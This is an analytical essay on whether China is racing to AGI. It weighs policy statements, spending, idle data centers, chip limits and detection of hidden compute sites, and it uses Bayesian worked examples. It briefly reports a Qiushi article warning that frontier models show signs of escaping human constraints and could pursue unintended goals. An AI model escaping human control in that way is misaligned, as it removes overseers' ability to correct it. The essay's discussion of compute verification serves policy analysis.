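The evidence that China is racing to AGI consists mainly of official statements. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* traces AGI through eight years of official documents. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, included general AI models and theory in its national AI plan. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, to seize the advantage in AI. By then, the city of Beijing had promised to explore new paths toward AGI, and Anhui province and Shanghai had started AGI programs.

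Most of the dispute depends on how to translate *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", as opposed to AI built for a single task such as recognizing faces. In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk presented the disagreement as a debate between a Believer and a Skeptic. The Believer points out that the Politburo used the phrase at a meeting in spring 2023, when ChatGPT had made AGI a popular topic. The Skeptic replies that a *People's Daily* article soon afterwards referred to the meeting and explained the phrase as AI that can do many tasks. The Skeptic's reply is good because Party newspapers often clarify what leaders meant, and it weakens every item on Jamestown's list that uses the same phrase.

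Jamestown also counts as evidence a 2018 speech in which Xi did not use the phrase, because it says the speech presupposed AGI ambitions. But if a speech supports the theory whether or not it mentions AGI, no speech can count against it.

The most important recent document is the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets policy through 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of short expert responses, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI, up from six in the previous plan. Johanna Costigan finds only one modest line about AGI, which encourages "exploration of development pathways toward general-purpose AI". The government's 2026 work report, which covers a single year, doesn't mention AGI. Leaders who expected AGI within two years would probably have mentioned it there, unless they wanted to keep the effort secret.

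The diffusion goals are much more specific. Arcesati reports in *China's next five-year bet on AI* that planners want AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Arcesati treats these numbers as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts, since it would be hard to check whether China had met them.

Company founders are blunter about AGI. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has called it the company's destination, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it a certainty. Thompson adds that a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in May 2026 showed Liang still devoted to the goal. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most observers believe. These statements are good evidence about the companies, but they are no better evidence of the Chinese government's plans than OpenAI's charter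 is of the US government's.

Judging by the hardware it attached to the term, China's industry ministry, at least, seems to have meant something fairly ordinary by "AGI". After the Politburo meeting, the ministry made "AGI" a focus of a funding round, alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. According to ChinaTalk's Skeptic, the projects were to set up data centers with just 1,024 GPUs by 2025. Matching the cluster behind Grok 4 would have taken about a hundred times as much hardware.

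### Following the money

Spending is usually better evidence than speeches, but the figures cover very different things.

| Spender | Amount | Average per year | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early national AI "megaproject" | $300 million | Not given | Dozens of small research projects |
| Bank of China, from 2025 | $140 billion over five years | $28 billion | Chips, data and algorithms, but also robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials |
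| Alibaba, from 2025 | $53 billion over three years | $18 billion | Cloud and AI infrastructure |
| "Big Fund", third round | $47 billion | Not given | Chipmaking |
| Four American hyperscalers, 2026 | $650 billion | $650 billion | Capital spending, largely on AI data centers |

The Believer's best example is the Bank of China program. The bank announced it in January 2025, with every major ministry in attendance, and its chairman described large AI models as a pillar of national security. The Skeptic answers that the money is spread over many industries and that state banks avoid speculative research. One would expect a government that wants AI adopted across the economy to spread its loans and investments broadly. A government racing to AGI might also help all these industries, but it would probably put far more of the money into a few enormous computing clusters.

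Chan (2026), a Brookings fellow who testified to a US House committee in April, said flatly that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. Chan contrasted Alibaba's $53 billion over three years with the $650 billion that four American companies planned to spend in one. This compares one company with four, but a broader comparison also shows a large gap. Ma (2026), in *Are Data Centers the Solution to China’s Renewables Excess Capacity?*, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the top American companies spent about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese ones.

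Ma also suggests that big Chinese technology companies may spend less because they rely as much on state-backed data centers as on their own. If so, counting only private spending leaves out the part of the buildup that would reveal most about the state.

Chan does think China has a program resembling the Manhattan Project, but one aimed at building a largely self-sufficient chip industry. The state is directing heavy spending toward chips, which every frontier developer needs. This is still weak evidence of a race to AGI, because a country that has lost access to foreign chips would also want its own for phones, cars and missiles.

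In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that there had been no signs of a major Chinese investment in a Manhattan-type project for AGI. They argued that American companies were racing one another and using fear of Chinese AGI to lobby against regulation. But Chinese officials have as much reason to play down the race as those companies have to exaggerate it.

### The building boom of 2023 and 2024

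An observer who watched only construction might have sided with the Believer and concluded that China was mobilizing for AGI. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the central government encouraged local officials to build AI data centers. By 2024 they and their partners had announced more than 500 and completed at least 150, according to AIwire's *China’s Race to Build AI Datacenters Has Hit a Wall* (2025), which summarizes an investigation by Caiwei Chen for MIT Technology Review.

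But Chinese news outlets then reported that up to 80% of the newly built computing capacity was unused. That estimate dates from early 2025 and covers only new capacity, not all of China's AI chips. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* similarly reports that some data centers in western China were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity.

Local politics explains much of the boom. Officials wanted to raise their regions' economic output and impress their superiors, so they offered developers subsidies, tax breaks and cheap rent. Beijing had not chosen Shaanxi province as a national computing hub, but the province built 22 large data centers in the hope of becoming one. Guizhou, often held up as a model, has not made a profit on its data centers.

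Many of the developers were speculating. Chen's sources described firms with little AI expertise that wanted subsidies, cheap electricity or state loans. They planned to rent chips to companies training large models, but customers soon became scarce. Of more than 140 companies that registered in 2024 to build such models, only about 10% were still active at the end of the year. DeepSeek's release of a strong free model then led smaller companies to give up training their own.

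Data centers in western China also responded slowly to users in the east, which The Strategist attributes to distance. Distance alone adds little delay, so the lack of fiber-optic cables in remote regions was probably the bigger problem.

The idle buildings are much better evidence of China's intentions than the 500 announcements. Chinese AI companies were short of chips at the time, so a government racing to AGI would have had strong reason to move the idle chips to its best developers. Xi instead scolded the provinces, asking whether all of them had to develop AI, computing power and new energy vehicles. A leader who urgently wanted AGI might also have complained about the waste, but it would be odd for a leader who considered AI the decisive technology of the century to list it alongside new energy vehicles.

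Jimmy Goodrich, an adviser to RAND, told Chen that Beijing may accept underused infrastructure as "a necessary evil" while it builds long-term capability, an explanation closer to hedging. The large chip orders of 2026 suggest that demand has grown since then, so the halls that were empty in early 2025 may no longer be empty.

### Surplus power and pooled computers

Where China builds its data centers can also mislead observers. Many of the largest are in Inner Mongolia and Ningxia, far from most of their users. Ma's explanation is that these regions have more wind and solar power than they can use, which is simpler than supposing that the builders wanted privacy. The Strategist reports that parts of western China still waste more than 30% of their renewable output. Solar power there can cost as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east.

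Since 2022, a national program called Eastern Data, Western Computing has steered data centers toward this cheap power. The government went further in its five-year energy plan in June 2026. Ma notes that planners now treat computing as an electrical load to connect directly to wind and solar farms. They hope it will absorb electricity that would otherwise go to waste, while other countries are objecting to China's exports of clean-energy equipment. Huawei's Horinger campus is in one of the clusters involved.

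Ma expects this policy to bring more Chinese spending on data centers over the next few years. Construction is therefore likely to surge even if nobody in the leadership changes their mind about AGI, so the surge will be weaker evidence of a race than it looks.

The main Five-Year Plan is meant to repair the damage from the boom. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China describes a national network that will pool computing capacity and send work to underused data centers. Beijing also wants more control over where local governments build, and companies to move from their own small server rooms to large public clouds. The Strategist adds that data centers are supposed to use at least 60% of their capacity. Developers may not build new large data centers in cities where existing ones use less than 50% of theirs.

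Schaefer's explanation fits the pooling of compute better than the start of a crash program does. The state can do little to speed up chip engineering, in this account, so it is trying to get more out of the chips it has. ChinaTalk, which judged that the Skeptic had the better case, said that radical centralization of resources and a change of tone could signal a shift. Pooling might look like such centralization, but a scheduling network sends many customers' jobs to many scattered buildings, which is of little use for a large pretraining run.

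Paul Triolo, also writing for DigiChina, notes that the planners also want to explore building "ultra-large" computing clusters. These could train frontier systems or serve millions of factories and offices. Once a cluster is built, the list of organizations allowed to use it will be better evidence of the state's intentions than its size.

### Lack of chips or lack of interest

All the comparisons of spending share a problem. Let W be the number of chips a country wants and K the most it can get. An outsider sees only

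chips obtained = the smaller of W and K

Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 imply that China had roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. If that was all it could get, its chip count and spending would have looked the same whether its government wanted 3 million or 20 million. ChinaTalk's Believer makes this argument, saying that if the Chinese had the chips, they would build the clusters. Chan agrees that export controls partly explain China's emphasis on efficient models.

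Chan also mentions a shortage of capital, but that constrains startups, and the state could relieve it by funding them. If Beijing has left its most ambitious developers short of money, that is partly a choice. Electricity isn't much of a constraint either. In *Inside China's mind on AI*, VandeHei (2026) cites an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years.

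To tell low interest in AGI from a low supply of chips, an observer can look at the choices that export controls leave open, such as how to use the chips already in the country. The Skeptic notes that China added an estimated 1 million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but that they were scattered across small sites.

Beijing also limited imports of Nvidia's H200 when the chip became available, in order to favor its own chipmakers, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Since late 2025 China has also offered electricity subsidies of up to 50% to data centers that use domestic chips, which are slower and use more power. A government that cared above all about the next two years would be unlikely to subsidize the use of worse chips.

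Beijing has also been willing to slow its companies down. Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new regulations and a license before opening it to the public. This is good evidence that the leadership valued control over quick deployment, though Baidu could keep training while the public release was delayed.

The table below gives rough guesses at how likely each observation would be under each of the three readings. The numbers are invented, but they help show where the evidence is strong.

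| Observation | Kind of evidence | If sprinting | If pursuing AGI long term | If seeking only diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official plans mention general AI | Words | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| "AGI" projects have about 1,000 GPUs | Planned construction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| AI spending is far below American levels | Money | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The state pours money into chipmaking | Money | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
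| Many new data centers sit idle | Construction | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Beijing limits imports of better chips | Purchases refused | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Low spending is the most popular argument against a race but one of the weaker ones, because export controls would hold spending down whether or not China was racing. The idle data centers are much stronger evidence. If they are five times as likely under diffusion as under a sprint, they would lower a 10% estimate of the probability of a sprint to about 2%.

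The last two columns are nearly the same, so none of these observations does much to distinguish a leadership that wants AGI eventually from one that only wants useful AI. Both would build chip factories, subsidize applications and avoid betting everything on a few clusters. This makes the dispute somewhat less sharp. Jamestown argues that frontier research and diffusion support each other, not that Beijing is running a moonshot, while Chan argues that diffusion comes first. Both accounts could fit the same infrastructure, and they would differ mainly over what the leadership would do if it came to believe that AGI was close.

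### Signs of a change in 2026

Much of the skeptics' evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and Thompson reports that experts are becoming less certain. Chinese developers now talk openly about AI that improves itself. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Thompson that the leadership now cares far more about AI than about any other technology, though Sheehan thinks Xi still values it mainly for what it can do for other industries.

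Confident claims about what Beijing believes can go out of date quickly. VandeHei wrote in September 2026 that China does not get worked up about rogue AI ending humanity. In November, the Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (Qing, 2026), which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

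The Believer had argued that people who fear AGI must think it is possible. That seems right, but a government that came to believe in AGI might race, negotiate, or do both. Qing's essay doesn't call for slowing down. ChinaTalk's two warning signs were a change of tone and radical centralization. The tone has begun to change, but Chinese chips are still spread among competing companies.

### How the United States looks from Beijing

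A Chinese analyst applying the same tests to the United States would find much stronger language. In 2024, the congressional commission called for a Manhattan Project-style AGI program. In its AI plan, which Chorzempa quotes, the Trump administration seeks "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Sheehan told Thompson that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said it would all be over if America lost AI to China.

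In September 2026 the Trump administration began replacing "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). The following month, the Washington Examiner reported that President Trump had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton.

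Analysts in Beijing have to guess what the new name means, just as analysts in Washington have to guess what *tongyong rengong zhineng* means. Many Americans would probably dismiss the name as branding and point out that a task force is not a laboratory. But if one cautious line in a Five-Year Plan is evidence of a race, a government that has renamed the whole field after superintelligence has given much more evidence of one.

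Some American conduct is also openly hostile. The CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that Chinese AI and semiconductor companies are legitimate targets for spying, which prompted the angry protest in Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). Spying and export controls would be consistent with an American sprint to AGI, but also with an effort only to stay ahead of a military rival, so they are weak evidence for distinguishing the two.

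In *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, the Chinese writer Zhou (2026) sees Washington abandoning its hands-off approach and tightening national control over AI. Zhou's evidence includes Bessent's talks with leading companies about placing roughly 5% of their shares in a vehicle the government would choose, and the $500 billion Stargate program, which Zhou describes Bessent as promoting.

But Stargate's backers are OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank, and they expect to make money from it. Zhou has mistaken a corporate buildup for a state's, which is easy to do from a distance. American companies' $650 billion in spending would look alarming as a government program, but customers and investors explain most of it. Zhou's reading would be more accurate if the government did take shares in the companies.

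Zhou also notes evidence that doesn't fit well with a US crash program. Foreign media reported that the US military used generative AI to choose targets in its operations against Iran, yet the Pentagon has labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou takes this as a sign of deep contradictions within the American government. A state concentrating its best people and chips on AGI would be unlikely to start such a dispute with a company it needed.

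### What the two governments say now

Both governments have recently talked about restraint, though not always consistently. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported in September that the two governments held their first AI dialogue while Trump was still publicly rejecting guardrails. According to China's account of that month's White House talks, described in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI.

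Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to stay under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). A day later, according to jacquesthibs, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but did not make clear what these would be. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one specific point, that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's published record of the meeting is short and adds little.

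An analyst in Beijing who relied on Trump's words would have had to revise their estimate within a day. Xi's words are more consistent but nearly as hard to interpret, because "human control" appeals both to a government worried about runaway AI and to one that wants powerful AI to obey the Party. VandeHei reports that in September China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that AI threatens "political security".

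China's position was much the same on November 27, in Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). The article repeats the call for human control and objects to countries that put their own security above everyone else's. It proposes cooperating first on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. These are sensible places to build trust, but they are easy to agree on partly because neither government would have to reveal what it runs on its largest clusters.

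## When little buildup is visible: hidden sites and efficient developers

An analyst can fail to find a large AI project that exists, either because they missed the site or because the developer needed much less hardware than expected. Finding nothing is still evidence against a project, and that evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find a real one.

### What an empty search is worth

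Let d be the probability that a search would have found a project if one existed. If the search never raises false alarms, the likelihood ratio for finding nothing is

1 − d

An analyst might start with a 10% estimate that a hidden site exists. If a search would have a 95% chance of finding such a site, an empty search lowers the estimate to about 0.6%. If the search would have only a 5% chance, the estimate falls only to about 9.5%.

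The value of d depends mostly on how large the project would have to be. Mike Kuiken, a member of the commission that called for an American AGI program, estimated that such a program would cost $10 billion to $30 billion over several years, according to The Washington Times (2025). At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per gigawatt, that would buy roughly 260 to 790 megawatts of working data center. A budget based on the Manhattan Project would be much larger. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan project get?* calculates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US GDP at its peak, which would be about $122 billion today, enough for more than 3 gigawatts.

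Even the cheapest of these programs would need as much power as two or three of the buildings at Abilene. Finding nothing is therefore strong evidence against a crash program on that scale, but little evidence against a project with a few thousand chips. An analyst who reports "no sign of a program" should also state the smallest program they would have expected to notice.

Some people behave as if d were zero. Kuiken said in May 2025 that he assumes China's best AI is "behind the curtain", and said Americans should always assume the same. This may be a sensible rule for military planners, who have to prepare for the worst. But if d were zero, no search could change anyone's estimate, as with a perfectly concealed campus at Beijing Military City. The rule also leaves out that Chinese companies have a good reason to show what they can do, because they want to win customers.

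### How small a site outsiders can see

*How to Catch a GPU* works out how detection changes with the size of a facility, for owners who are not trying to hide.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
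| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A 10-megawatt AI data center stands out because its cooling equipment is unusually large for a building of about 2,000 square meters, which is all the space the computers need. Only 3% of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 megawatt, this mismatch disappears. The paper concludes that outsiders can find most sites of around 10,000 H100-equivalents, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect.

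Electricity records become less useful in the same way. There are perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses in the United States use about as much power as the smallest of them.

The 10-megawatt limit comes largely from one test. In 2025, Joshua Clymer built a program to recognize data centers in satellite images. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range.

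*How to Catch a GPU* does not give the number of sites above 10 megawatts, which makes the perfect score hard to interpret. If there were ten, a classifier that misses a quarter of such sites would still find them all about 6% of the time. If there were 100, a miss rate above 3% would be unlikely. According to the paper, its limit depends on a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

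Finding a data center somewhere in a country is also harder than recognizing one in an image. If a classifier examined a million buildings and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, someone would have to check 1,000 false leads. Epoch AI mostly avoids this problem by starting from news and permits, but 404 Media reports that it acknowledges some data centers are too obscure to appear in news stories, rumors or existing databases. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in early August 2026, and Epoch AI adds others as it verifies them, so a site's absence is poor evidence that it doesn't exist.

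Deliberate concealment weakens all these results. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that under such concealment, nobody could fully rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

IFP recommends that US intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI compute without another country's cooperation. An agency with this ability could conclude much more from a search that finds nothing than a research group can, but it might be unable to explain its conclusions to the public.

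### Chips that nobody has traced

Analysts who can't find a hidden data center can still estimate how large it could be from the number of chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's ownership data link all but about 4.5 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. *How to Catch a GPU* argues that further work could probably trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number is a rough upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

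The bound is loose, since a million H100-equivalents is ten times what xAI used for Grok 4. But one owner would need nearly all the missing chips to reach it. At a single site, those chips would draw about a gigawatt, 100 times the level below which sites become hard to spot. Heat therefore sets a tighter limit on the size of a single hidden site than sales records do.

A more serious problem with the bound is that a chip counts as traced once researchers know who owns it, even if they don't know what it's used for. Google's 5 million H100-equivalents all count as traced. A secret project inside a company with a large known fleet wouldn't use any of the missing million, so counting chips could not reveal it.

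The bound will also rise as factories produce more chips. If 5% of the world's chips remain untraced, the number of untraced chips will grow from 1 million to 10 million as the total grows from 20 million to 200 million.

No search can completely rule out a hidden project, so governments have to decide how much doubt they will accept. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls the negotiations over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year, and Washington wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty was tolerable, and Daley points out that neither came from a technical expert. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, which were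 the hardest to verify.

An AI agreement could easily end up the same way, with rules for large, visible clusters and none for small ones. Daley's example is an agreement to declare large training runs in advance. It would require known data centers to keep records of how they use their chips, but nobody can request records from a data center they haven't found.

### Why a hidden project's share of compute matters

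Suppose that a search does miss something. How much harm the hidden project could do depends partly on how much compute everyone else has.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to slow the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that is smarter than people in every way. Its six authors present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Neither country trusts the other, so *AI 2040* also covers what would happen if one of them cheated. In one branch, a covert project has about 500,000 of the world's roughly 200 million H100-equivalents, or 0.25%. About half of the world's compute goes to AI research and development, so open research has around 200 times as much compute as the covert project.

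This is one point in a wide range. A supplement to the scenario, quoted in a reader's comment on *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, estimates that China could get between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. With 200 million H100-equivalents in the world, that would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The estimate assumes a well-run effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal.

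The authors care about the share because they expect AI to speed up AI research, which they call an intelligence explosion. A covert project would be most dangerous if it got through this process first. Their best guess is that a tenfold cut in compute makes the process about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship held for larger cuts, a project with 200 times less compute would be about 60 times slower, with a range of 18 to 120. Such a large extrapolation is not very reliable, but it helps explain why the authors think their deal could survive some cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author contributed some of the scenario's text, they expect inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips and think a project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

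Research secrets complicate the calculation. Daniel Kokotajlo says in Axios' *First look* that AI companies should be open about everything except their models' weights. A covert project could then copy everyone's methods. Kokotajlo and his coauthors accept this because the project could not copy everyone's compute, and their plan limits new methods much more strictly than new chips.

A project's share of the world's compute is the right measure for a race, but some dangers depend on the absolute amount. The 500,000 H100-equivalents in the scenario are five times what xAI used for Grok 4. Someone who wanted a system for cyberattacks would care mainly about having enough compute to build it. Others would hold more compute, but that would help only if defenders used it to find and fix the weaknesses first.

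The share also depends on what other developers are doing. One alternative to the proposed slowdown is an indefinite halt to frontier development. A hidden project of the same size would be more dangerous under a halt, because it might be the only one still making progress. A government that agreed to a halt would therefore need to be better at finding hidden projects than one that agreed to a slowdown.

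### DeepSeek R1

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, surprised observers in January 2025 with R1, a model it had not hidden. R1 reasons through a problem step by step before answering, and on mathematics and programming tests it roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview about four months earlier. Many Americans had expected export controls to keep Chinese developers much further behind. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in May 2024 that the United States was two or three years ahead. A week after R1's release, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors worried that developers would need fewer chips.

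DeepSeek built R1 with modest hardware. Its technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, describes a cluster of 2,048 H800 chips. Training V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, or just under two months, and cost about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. DeepSeek later reported in Nature that turning V3 into R1 cost another $294,000.

A cluster of that size needs only 2 or 3 megawatts, less than the largest site that Clymer's classifier missed. If it had been in its own building, even a complete list of data centers above 10 megawatts would not have included it.

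The $5.6 million covers only part of what it cost DeepSeek to catch up with OpenAI, though people soon began to quote it as the full price. DeepSeek's report says the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The figure is also based on an assumed rental price, so it doesn't show what the company had to spend to own its chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent, a hedge fund called High-Flyer, had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation, and that the servers cost about $1.6 billion.

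Both numbers can be roughly right because one is the cost of a training run and the other is the cost of a company's equipment. Final training runs used about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If the same was true of DeepSeek, the $5.9 million for V3 and R1 would imply nearly $60 million of research compute in total, which is still very little by American standards.

The buildup had also been visible. High-Flyer, a hedge fund, bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in 2022, and DeepSeek's engineers described the cluster in a 2024 paper. But analysts could assume that a hedge fund wanted the chips to trade faster, so they had little reason to look for another explanation.

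Some of DeepSeek's efficiency may have come from distilling other companies' models. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, which can save a lot of compute. OpenAI said shortly after the release that it had evidence of DeepSeek doing this with its models. DeepSeek later denied doing so deliberately but acknowledged that the web pages it trained on included text from OpenAI's models. Anthropic wants the US government to disrupt Chinese distillation of American models, but it has a commercial interest in this because it competes with the Chinese developers. If distillation explains much of their progress, a developer with a small buildup may be able to follow the leaders closely but not overtake them.

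Later events mostly support that view. According to Chan, the best Chinese models in April 2026 were still several months or more behind the American ones, and Chinese startups in particular were short of compute. Brookings sees this shortage and government policy as pushing Chinese developers toward other kinds of progress. R1 also did not reduce the demand for chips, and American companies went on to spend far more on data centers than before.

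R1 therefore shows that a developer with few visible chips need not be years behind, though it gives little reason to doubt that leading the field takes an enormous buildup. An analyst who watched data centers in 2024 would have correctly identified who was ahead but overestimated the gap.

### Why a fixed threshold tells less each year

Proposals to regulate AI often set a threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer needs permission or must not proceed. A common approximation for the compute in a training run is

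operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and uses 37 billion parameters (the model's internal numbers) to process each one, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the training run. *How to Catch a GPU* compares four proposed international agreements that would prohibit training above a set number of operations. The limit is 10²⁴ in one, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two, so only the first would have prohibited V3's training.

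Algorithmic progress makes thresholds like these less informative, because developers find methods that reach the same performance with less compute. Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months.

At that rate, a capability that takes a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents today would take 12,500 in two years and about 4,400 in three, dropping below the 10,000 mark after a little over two years. The heat would fall faster, because newer chips also do more work per watt. If work per watt keeps improving by a factor of 1.6 a year, a capability that needs a 100-megawatt site now would need only a 10-megawatt site in about 18 months, which is near the limit of what Clymer's classifier could find.

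These calculations assume that a small developer benefits from new methods as much as a large one. That may not be true, because some methods work well only in very large training runs. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists this among its open questions and suggests encouraging research into such methods, since they would help legal projects much more than covert ones.

Over time, a fixed threshold also catches more systems that raise little concern. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that 10 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2026, and more than 200 by 2030. By 2030, a training run of that size might no longer distinguish the world's leading developers from other companies with good products, as it would have in 2026.

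Regulators can lower the threshold to keep up with algorithmic progress, but they would then have to search for smaller sites among many more similar-looking buildings. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, no agreement between countries that distrust each other could work, because anyone might be hiding a few small supercomputers. Well before then, analysts will need to set a date after which they stop relying on a search that found nothing. Finding no unexplained site above 10 megawatts in a country would be fairly reassuring about frontier systems in 2026, but much less so in 2029, even if the analysts had searched just as carefully.

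## Combining the signs and deciding whether to act

Analysts usually have to judge several signs at once. A government watching a rival may see chip orders, building sites and power contracts in the same month. It has to combine them into one estimate of the rival's intentions, then decide whether that estimate justifies acting.

### A worked example

All the probabilities in this example are invented. An analyst starts with a 10% chance that a rival state is running a crash program. The analyst then sees the country's largest AI company buy chips in bulk, build an enormous campus and sign contracts for power. Later, the state starts taking chips away from commercial users. Multiplying the odds by each likelihood ratio in turn gives the estimates in the last column.

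| Observation | Probability with a program | Probability without one | Likelihood ratio | Estimate so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk chip buying | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 12% |
| Construction | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.12 | 13% |
| Power deals | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.13 | 14% |
| State takes chips from commercial users | 0.60 | 0.05 | 12 | 67% |

The first three signs would probably get most of the news coverage, but together they raise the estimate by only four percentage points, because a company with hundreds of millions of customers would probably do all three anyway. A government is much less likely to have an ordinary reason to take working chips from a successful industry. It would take about 19 independent signs, each as weak as one of the first three, to move the estimate as far as that fourth sign does.

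The 0.60 allows for a program that uses only new chips, or moves old ones without anyone noticing. An analyst who looks for such a transfer and doesn't find one should lower the estimate from 14% to about 7%, which is below the initial 10% even though the chips, campus and power contracts are all real. A briefing that listed only what the analyst found would leave readers too worried.

The result depends heavily on the 0.05. If governments without a crash program take chips from companies twice as often as the analyst thinks, the estimate is 50% instead of 67%. If the country has just lost its foreign chip supply, officials might well ration chips to keep hospitals and the army running. Raising the 0.05 to 0.30 for that reason lowers the estimate to 25%. An analyst with a week to spare would therefore do better to study why governments ration chips than to look for another campus.

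### Signs that share a cause

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that once the analyst knows whether there is a program, seeing one sign doesn't make the others more likely. Chips, buildings and power aren't independent, because a company that buys a million chips needs buildings to house them and electricity to run them.

If all three signs come from one investment boom, the analyst should count them as one sign. Using only the strongest of the three ratios raises the estimate from 10% to about 12%. It is more exact to ask how likely each new sign is given the ones already seen. Once the chips are ordered, the probability of the building might be 0.99 if there is a program and 0.98 if there isn't, a ratio of about 1.01. The building confirms that the company is serious about its chips, but it is almost no evidence of why the company wants them.

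The error from treating related signs as independent grows with the number of signs. Ten independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, would raise a 10% estimate to about 86%. If all ten came from the same boom, they would count as one sign, and the estimate should rise only to about 14%. A long list of signs can therefore mislead more than a short one, especially if different teams compile it and nobody checks whether the signs share a cause.

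Rarer signs can share a cause too. A government that expects a war might requisition chips, restrict researchers' travel and put soldiers around data centers without wanting AGI. Two signs together are the strongest evidence when their innocent explanations are unrelated. Rationing could explain why a developer moved chips away from a popular app, and a new startup could explain why a group of leading researchers resigned, but it would be quite a coincidence if both happened in the same month.

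The starting estimate also matters a great deal.

| Prior | After three generic signs | If they count once | After three generic signs and the chip transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 15% |
| 10% | 14% | 12% | 67% |
| 30% | 39% | 34% | 88% |
| 50% | 60% | 54% | 95% |

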